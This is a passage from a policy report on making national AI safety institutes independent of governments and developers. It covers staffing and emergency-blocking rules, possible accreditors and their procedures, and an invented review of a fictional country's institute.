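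Rules on later employment should cover jobs in ministers' offices as well as at companies. Staff should have to immediately report any job talks with a developer and stop working on its models. After leaving, testers might have to wait six months before joining a developer, and the director two years. The institute should pay them for as long as the ban keeps them out of work, because few specialists will accept the job otherwise. The institute in the earlier example had 120 staff, a budget of $40 million and an average salary of $200,000. If 12 people left it for AI companies each year and each received six months' pay, the rule would cost $1.2 million, or 3% of the budget.

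The hardest question is who may stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, while Anthropic wants a judge to guard against abuse. Anthropic's June framework contained a sensible compromise, a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it. A regulator could block a model for, say, 14 days based on a written finding by the institute, and the judge would then weigh the harm of blocking the model against that of releasing it. If the regulator did nothing for three days, the institute should be able to go to the judge itself. Otherwise, a government could protect its favourite company by failing to act. In the United States, the constitutional limits on independent officials might prevent the institute from going to the judge itself.

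The institute should also publish a record of every approach about a particular test from a minister, an official or a company. It should do so within a month unless security requires a delay. The record would include requests to postpone a report and job offers to the person writing it. The accreditation committee set a useful precedent when it disclosed that Egypt had approached its members. The record would miss an informal hint over dinner, but having to record such conversations would give staff a good reason to cut them short.

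## Who could accredit AI oversight bodies, and by what procedure?

A government can call its AI safety institute independent without having to prove it to anyone. GANHRI's committee checks such claims for human rights institutions, but no equivalent exists for AI institutes. The candidate accreditors are the institutes' own international network, a UN-linked body, a committee of peers and outsiders, and the technical system that already accredits laboratories.

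### The institutes' own network

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guide for evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. They know enough to judge each other's methods and could start reviewing each other without a treaty.

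But the network has been moving away from questions of oversight. In December 2025 its members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later NIST (2026) promised that the American centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. This is not improper, since delegates normally speak for their governments, but that role leaves them badly placed to judge whether another country's institute is independent of that country's government.

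In *Foundations for the future*, a paper on designing institutions for AI, Stix (2021) warns that a coordinating body "will inherently only amplify the mutual interest of its members". Most of these institutes lack a statute that limits ministers' control, so they share an interest in a lenient rule about the legal basis an institute must have.

### A UN body, or peers with outsiders

A UN-linked body could include China, which does not belong to the network, and countries that have no institute but use AI systems tested elsewhere. The UN human rights office has also shown that UN staff can run a secretariat while others make the decisions. But governments would first have to agree on the standard. The Paris Principles took more than two years to go from a workshop to adoption by the General Assembly, even though no government saw them as part of a technological rivalry. The dispute over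 who runs the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel on AI suggests that a neutral host would be hard to find.

A committee of both peers and outsiders looks more promising, because peers know how a developer can weaken a test without refusing it, and outsiders have no institute of their own to protect. Auditors and privacy regulators would make good outside members because both have long had to defend their own independence.

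### What laboratory accreditation tests

A laboratory that tests drinking water can already have its results accepted abroad if a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, confirms that it follows the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Foreign accreditation bodies in turn check UKAS against ISO/IEC 17011, which covers accreditors' competence, consistency and impartiality (ISO, 2017). Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has overseen the arrangement under which countries accept each other's accredited results.

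This system tests competence and impartiality, but not independence from government. ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) defines impartiality as objectivity, which means a laboratory has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so they do not affect its work. ISO took the definition from an earlier standard and deleted the word "independence" from its list of related terms.

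ACCREDIA (2022), the Italian accreditor, gives examples of what this allows. A laboratory may belong to its main client, or earn much of its income from a few customers, if it has analysed the risk. It cannot be accredited unless its management has formally committed to impartiality. These rules are sensible for a factory's laboratory, but they would let an AI institute belong to a ministry that buys AI. The standard also forbids letting "other pressures" compromise impartiality. An assessor might therefore ask about pressure from the minister, but a careful risk analysis could satisfy the assessor.

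Accreditors have begun to work on AI. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) reports that ANAB, an American accreditor, accredited a laboratory run by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The laboratory evaluates robots and other machines that companies develop with NVIDIA's safety system. The announcement calls this "Independent Assurance", although NVIDIA has an interest in its customers' success. The laboratory may do excellent work, but a public oversight body needs a stricter test of independence.

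AI institutes should still seek technical accreditation, because an independent institute can be bad at testing. In a proficiency test, several laboratories examine the same item and an assessor compares their results with criteria set in advance. AI institutes could each test the same model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and any that missed a weakness the others found would have to explain why. ACCREDIA also requires a laboratory to update its risk analysis when its corporate structure changes, even if the staff stay the same. Such an update would have been useful for Britain's institute when its ministry disappeared.

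Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UKAS certify British firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, against requirements the institute would help set. That would give Britain more competent testers, but someone else would still have to examine the institute's relationship with ministers.

### How auditors and privacy regulators check each other

National audit offices check how governments spend public money, and they review each other through INTOSAI, their international organisation. According to INTOSAI's *Peer review according to ISSAI 5600 revised*, these reviews are voluntary and the office under review need not accept the conclusions. Under INTOSAI's *GUID 1900* (2025), the parties can choose which areas to examine and can include experts from outside the profession. A few offices, such as those of the United States and Indonesia, must undergo review.

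INTOSAI's *Cross-cutting Report Peer Reviews on Independence* (2024) describes a series of reviews focused on audit offices' independence, in which reviewers compared the offices' circumstances with the international standards. According to INTOSAI's *Lessons Learnt Peer Reviews on Independence* (2024), the teams worked on site and usually consisted of three Austrians and one colleague from the region. On-site reviewers can talk to junior staff without the director in the room, which is difficult in a short interview in Geneva. However, voluntary reviews mainly reach offices that want to be reviewed.

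In emergencies, audit offices can turn to a rapid response scheme run by the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI). IDI's *SAI Independence Rapid Advocacy Mechanism (SIRAM)* lists the events the scheme covers, including attempts to remove an office's head, delays in appointing one, and changes to the budget or the audit law. IDI's *Work Stream Annual Report 2025 Independent SAIs* (2026) gives a total of 48 threats reported by offices. IDI takes this as a sign that offices value the scheme. The number of reports does not show that the scheme works, and IDI adds that threats resurfaced in some older cases in 2025.

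Privacy regulators are a closer model for AI institutes, because they oversee companies as well as governments. The Global Privacy Assembly has accredited more than 130 of them. Its founding standard, *Criteria and Rules for Credentials Committee and the Accreditation Principles* (2001), calls for freedom from political interference and the ability to "withstand the influence of vested interests", which the Paris Principles do not mention. Typical guarantees include a fixed term, removal only for incapacity, neglect or serious misconduct, and the power to start investigations.

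The privacy regulators' standard is three pages long, and they adopted it at one conference. AI institutes could therefore write their own quickly if they wanted one. They would have to change one rule, that an authority must have supervisory powers and not just advise, because it would exclude the British and American institutes.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Membership Application* (2022) requires an applicant to name the person or body that appoints its head and to explain the appointment process. A subcommittee examines the application, the executive committee makes a recommendation, and the members decide, according to the assembly's *Become a Member*. The checks are weaker after admission because, under the *GPA Rules and Procedures* (2021), the assembly relies on members to report their own failings, or on at least three members to request a review of another.

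Saudi Arabia's application shows both the speed of this procedure and its main fault. In September 2025 the executive committee recommended admitting the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, but members questioned its independence. The members gave the authority until 31 December to submit better documents and explain changes to its board. The following March the committee circulated a new recommendation and allowed two weeks for objections. Nobody objected, and the authority became a member on 9 April, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025).

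The case took less than seven months, whereas GANHRI has deferred some cases for years. But the assembly's resolution does not explain what settled the doubts, and no member had to defend the decision because silence counted as consent. An accreditor for AI institutes should copy the deadline but require a recorded vote with published reasons.

### Few institutes, secret work and rival states

GANHRI has about 120 members, but there are only a dozen or so AI institutes. If three of 12 institutes sat on a committee at a time, for three-year terms, all 12 would serve within 12 years. Each would soon be judged by institutes it had judged, which would encourage all of them to be lenient. Institutes might also refuse to join if the test were a strict pass or fail, because most would fail on legal basis alone.

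One advantage of the small number is that a committee could spend more time on each institute. If it reviewed 12 institutes every three years, it would handle four a year. GANHRI's committee spends 65 hours on about 19 institutions in one session. With the same hours for four institutes, the new committee could spend about 16 hours on each.

Secrecy is a limited obstacle to reviewing independence, because reviewers mostly need appointment records, budgets and contracts, which are rarely classified. For tests, the AI Security Institute reports that a paper by Canada's institute supports "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and ways around safeguards. If an institute withholds a whole report, a security-cleared judge from its own country could check the stated reasons against the contents and tell the committee only whether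 they match. The judge might defer too readily to the government, and foreign reviewers would struggle to notice.

Rivalry between states is harder to overcome. The White House has already kept American models from British testers, and it might treat a critical review of its own centre as an attack on American industry. China's government would probably distrust a scheme designed by American allies. A scheme that waited for both countries might never begin, so it would be better to start with willing countries and let others join later.

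### What could serve as a reward

Human rights institutions with an A grade may speak at the UN, but AI institutes have no comparable privilege to gain or lose. Mutual recognition of test results could serve as one. If one recognised institute had tested a model, the others would accept the result instead of repeating the test.

The hypothetical institute with a budget of $40 million spent $6 million a year on computing for basic tests of 12 models. If three such institutes each tested four of those models and accepted each other's results, each would save $4 million a year, enough for two more in-depth tests at $2 million each. A government would therefore lose money if its institute lost recognition, whereas it may be glad to see its human rights institution lose the right to speak.

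Developers would benefit too, since they would have to prepare each model for fewer tests. They might then lobby a government to protect its institute's independence. This incentive is weak for now, because most countries do not require a test before release and developers can decline repeated tests. It would become much stronger if several countries made testing compulsory.

To stop developers from choosing the most lenient institute, the scheme should assign each model to an institute by lot and preserve the other institutes' right to repeat any test. It should require technical accreditation as well as an independence review, so that no government has to accept results from honest but incompetent testers.

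### Could the Manchester Compact carry the scheme?

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Under the third aim, "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". The announcement does not explain who would decide whether those experts are independent and contains no plan to accredit public institutes.

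The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the government hopes for agreement at the summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The standards could still include a definition of independence from both companies and ministers. The prime minister has already discussed the plans with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have a stake in how the standards define independence from companies.

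Britain is an awkward sponsor, however. Its institute coordinates the network, is drafting the standards and would be one of the first bodies under review. Burnham also wants international principles before a British AI bill, and Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for the bill. Britain might therefore ask other countries to protect their institutes by law while its own has no legal protection.

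Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board. That is probably right for limits on dangerous systems, since an agreement without the leading developers' governments would achieve little. But a clause on independence from government would get weaker the more governments had to approve it. The compact could instead contain a modest sentence: "Each government with an AI institute shall publish the rules that govern it, and may submit it to independent review." The governments that chose review could then set up the committee themselves.

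### A procedure with fixed dates

The committee might have seven members. Three would come from AI institutes, chosen by lot. INTOSAI, the Global Privacy Assembly and GANHRI would nominate one each, if they agreed to take part, and Global Accreditation Cooperation would nominate a technical assessor. These four outside members would form a majority. Nobody from an AI company or a ministry could serve, and members would withdraw from cases involving their own country.

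AI institutes should pay into a common fund in proportion to their budgets. The fund would employ the secretariat and cover committee members' travel. Members of GANHRI's committee pay for their own travel, as did members of the privacy regulators' first credentials committee.

Three rules would prevent long delays and reliance on promises. The committee would judge only laws in force and practices it could document, so a draft bill or a minister's letter would not count. It would publish the evidence behind each finding, except security details and the names of people at risk. An institute would automatically lose recognition at its reform deadline unless the committee voted that the new rules met the standard. The committee could extend a deadline once, by six months, and only if an election had interrupted a bill.

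The automatic loss of recognition matters most. When reviewers have to vote to impose a penalty, a government gains by persuading them to wait. Under this rule, the government would lose its recognition if they waited.

### The review of an invented institute

Marland, an invented country, has an AI institute with 40 testers. On 1 February 2028 the institute sends the committee its founding decree, its budget, the records of its last director's appointment, its contracts with developers and every written instruction from ministers. It also posts the file online, leaving out a few passages on security.

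Outsiders have until 1 April to respond. Two former testers write confidentially that the ministry held back reports, and a developer complains that the institute tested its model more harshly than a rival's. The institute has a month to answer.

In June three reviewers spend four days at the institute. They interview the director, the official who controls the budget and eight employees they pick from the payroll. They choose ten tests from the institute's register and trace each one from plan to publication. They find that the extra tests on the developer's model were justified because it could use more tools than the rival developer's model. A ministry official offers to show them a confidential bill that would solve every problem, but they decline to consider it.

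The institute gets 28 days to correct factual errors in the draft. On 1 October the committee publishes a finding on each feature:

| Feature | Evidence | Finding | Who must act, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial decree | Not met | Parliament, 1 April 2030 |
| Remit | Covers serious risks, excludes judging lawful opinions | Met | Nobody |
| Director | Open competition, but the minister can dismiss at will | Not met | Parliament, 1 April 2030 |
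| Money | Own budget line, paid on time | Met | Nobody |
| Staff | Two testers on loan from a developer | Not met | Institute, 1 January 2029 |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Not met | Parliament, 1 April 2030 |
| Publication | Ministry delayed two of 18 reports by five months | Partly met | Ministry, 1 January 2029 |

The last column shows that the institute is responsible for one failing and the state for the others, which GANHRI's single grade does not reveal.

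Marland's test results receive provisional recognition until April 2030. This is generous to an institute that fails four of the seven accreditation tests, but without a provisional stage hardly any institute could join. By January the borrowed testers have left, and the committee changes the finding on staff to "met". The ministry has also published an order giving up its power to delay reports, but the finding on that power stays at "partly met" because the ministry could revoke the order at any time.

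In November 2029 the institute reports that the tax ministry's fraud detector has accused thousands of innocent people. On the 12th the minister dismisses the director, citing a loss of confidence. A special review opens automatically the next day, so no friendly government can lobby the committee to prevent it. The minister, the acting director and the dismissed director each have 14 days to give their account. The rule guarantees the dismissed director a hearing because, in Mauritius, the replacements for the dismissed commissioners answered for the commission.

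While the review continues, Marland's new test results carry a warning. If a tribunal had found that the director took bribes, the committee could have removed the warning within days. But the minister has not charged the director or held a hearing, and on 11 January 2030 the committee stops recognizing new results. Developers that expected to test only once, in Marland, now face further tests abroad, and they complain to the finance minister.

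Parliament passes the promised law in March. The confidential draft had let only a tribunal dismiss the director, but the final version also lets the minister do so "in the public interest". On 1 April the committee finds that Marland now meets the standard on legal basis and access but still fails on the rules for dismissing the director, so recognition stays suspended. If the reviewers had relied on the draft in 2028, they would have credited Marland with a safeguard that parliament later removed.

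The committee cannot reinstate the director, and a government that cares little about recognition can ignore it. The procedure also punishes the institute's staff for decisions they opposed. But the committee responded to the dismissal in 60 days, and anyone consulting the list in 2030 would see that Marland's institute is not independent.

### Should state institutes have this role at all?

Some critics would object to accrediting these institutes because they think governments should not hold this role. Park (2025), in *Why Ethical AI Governance must be Multi-stakeholder, not AI Safety Institutes*, accepts government research into AI's harms but fears that regulation would let governments control how people think, for example by listing "false information" to remove from training data or demanding an impossible neutrality from search results. Park cites a Chinese AI system's responses denying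 any knowledge of Tiananmen Square, and warns of "government cartels" that help each other gain such control. On this view, accreditation could lend legitimacy to censorship.

The danger is real, and peer review by governments' own employees would do little to reduce it. But the objection is strongest against a body that decides what a model may say about politics, and much weaker against one that tests whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. Park also leaves open a regulatory role for these institutes in keeping control of AI that has surpassed humans.

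Most private evaluators would depend on developers instead, and would struggle to get the classified information that some tests require. Private evaluators and universities should test models as well, and a state institute should have no power to stop them or to approve their findings.

Park's concern is a good reason to keep outsiders in the majority and to include remit in the review. If a minister told Marland's institute to count criticism of the government as a safety fault, the institute would have to include the instruction in its next file, and a tester who saw the instruction could report it to the committee in confidence.
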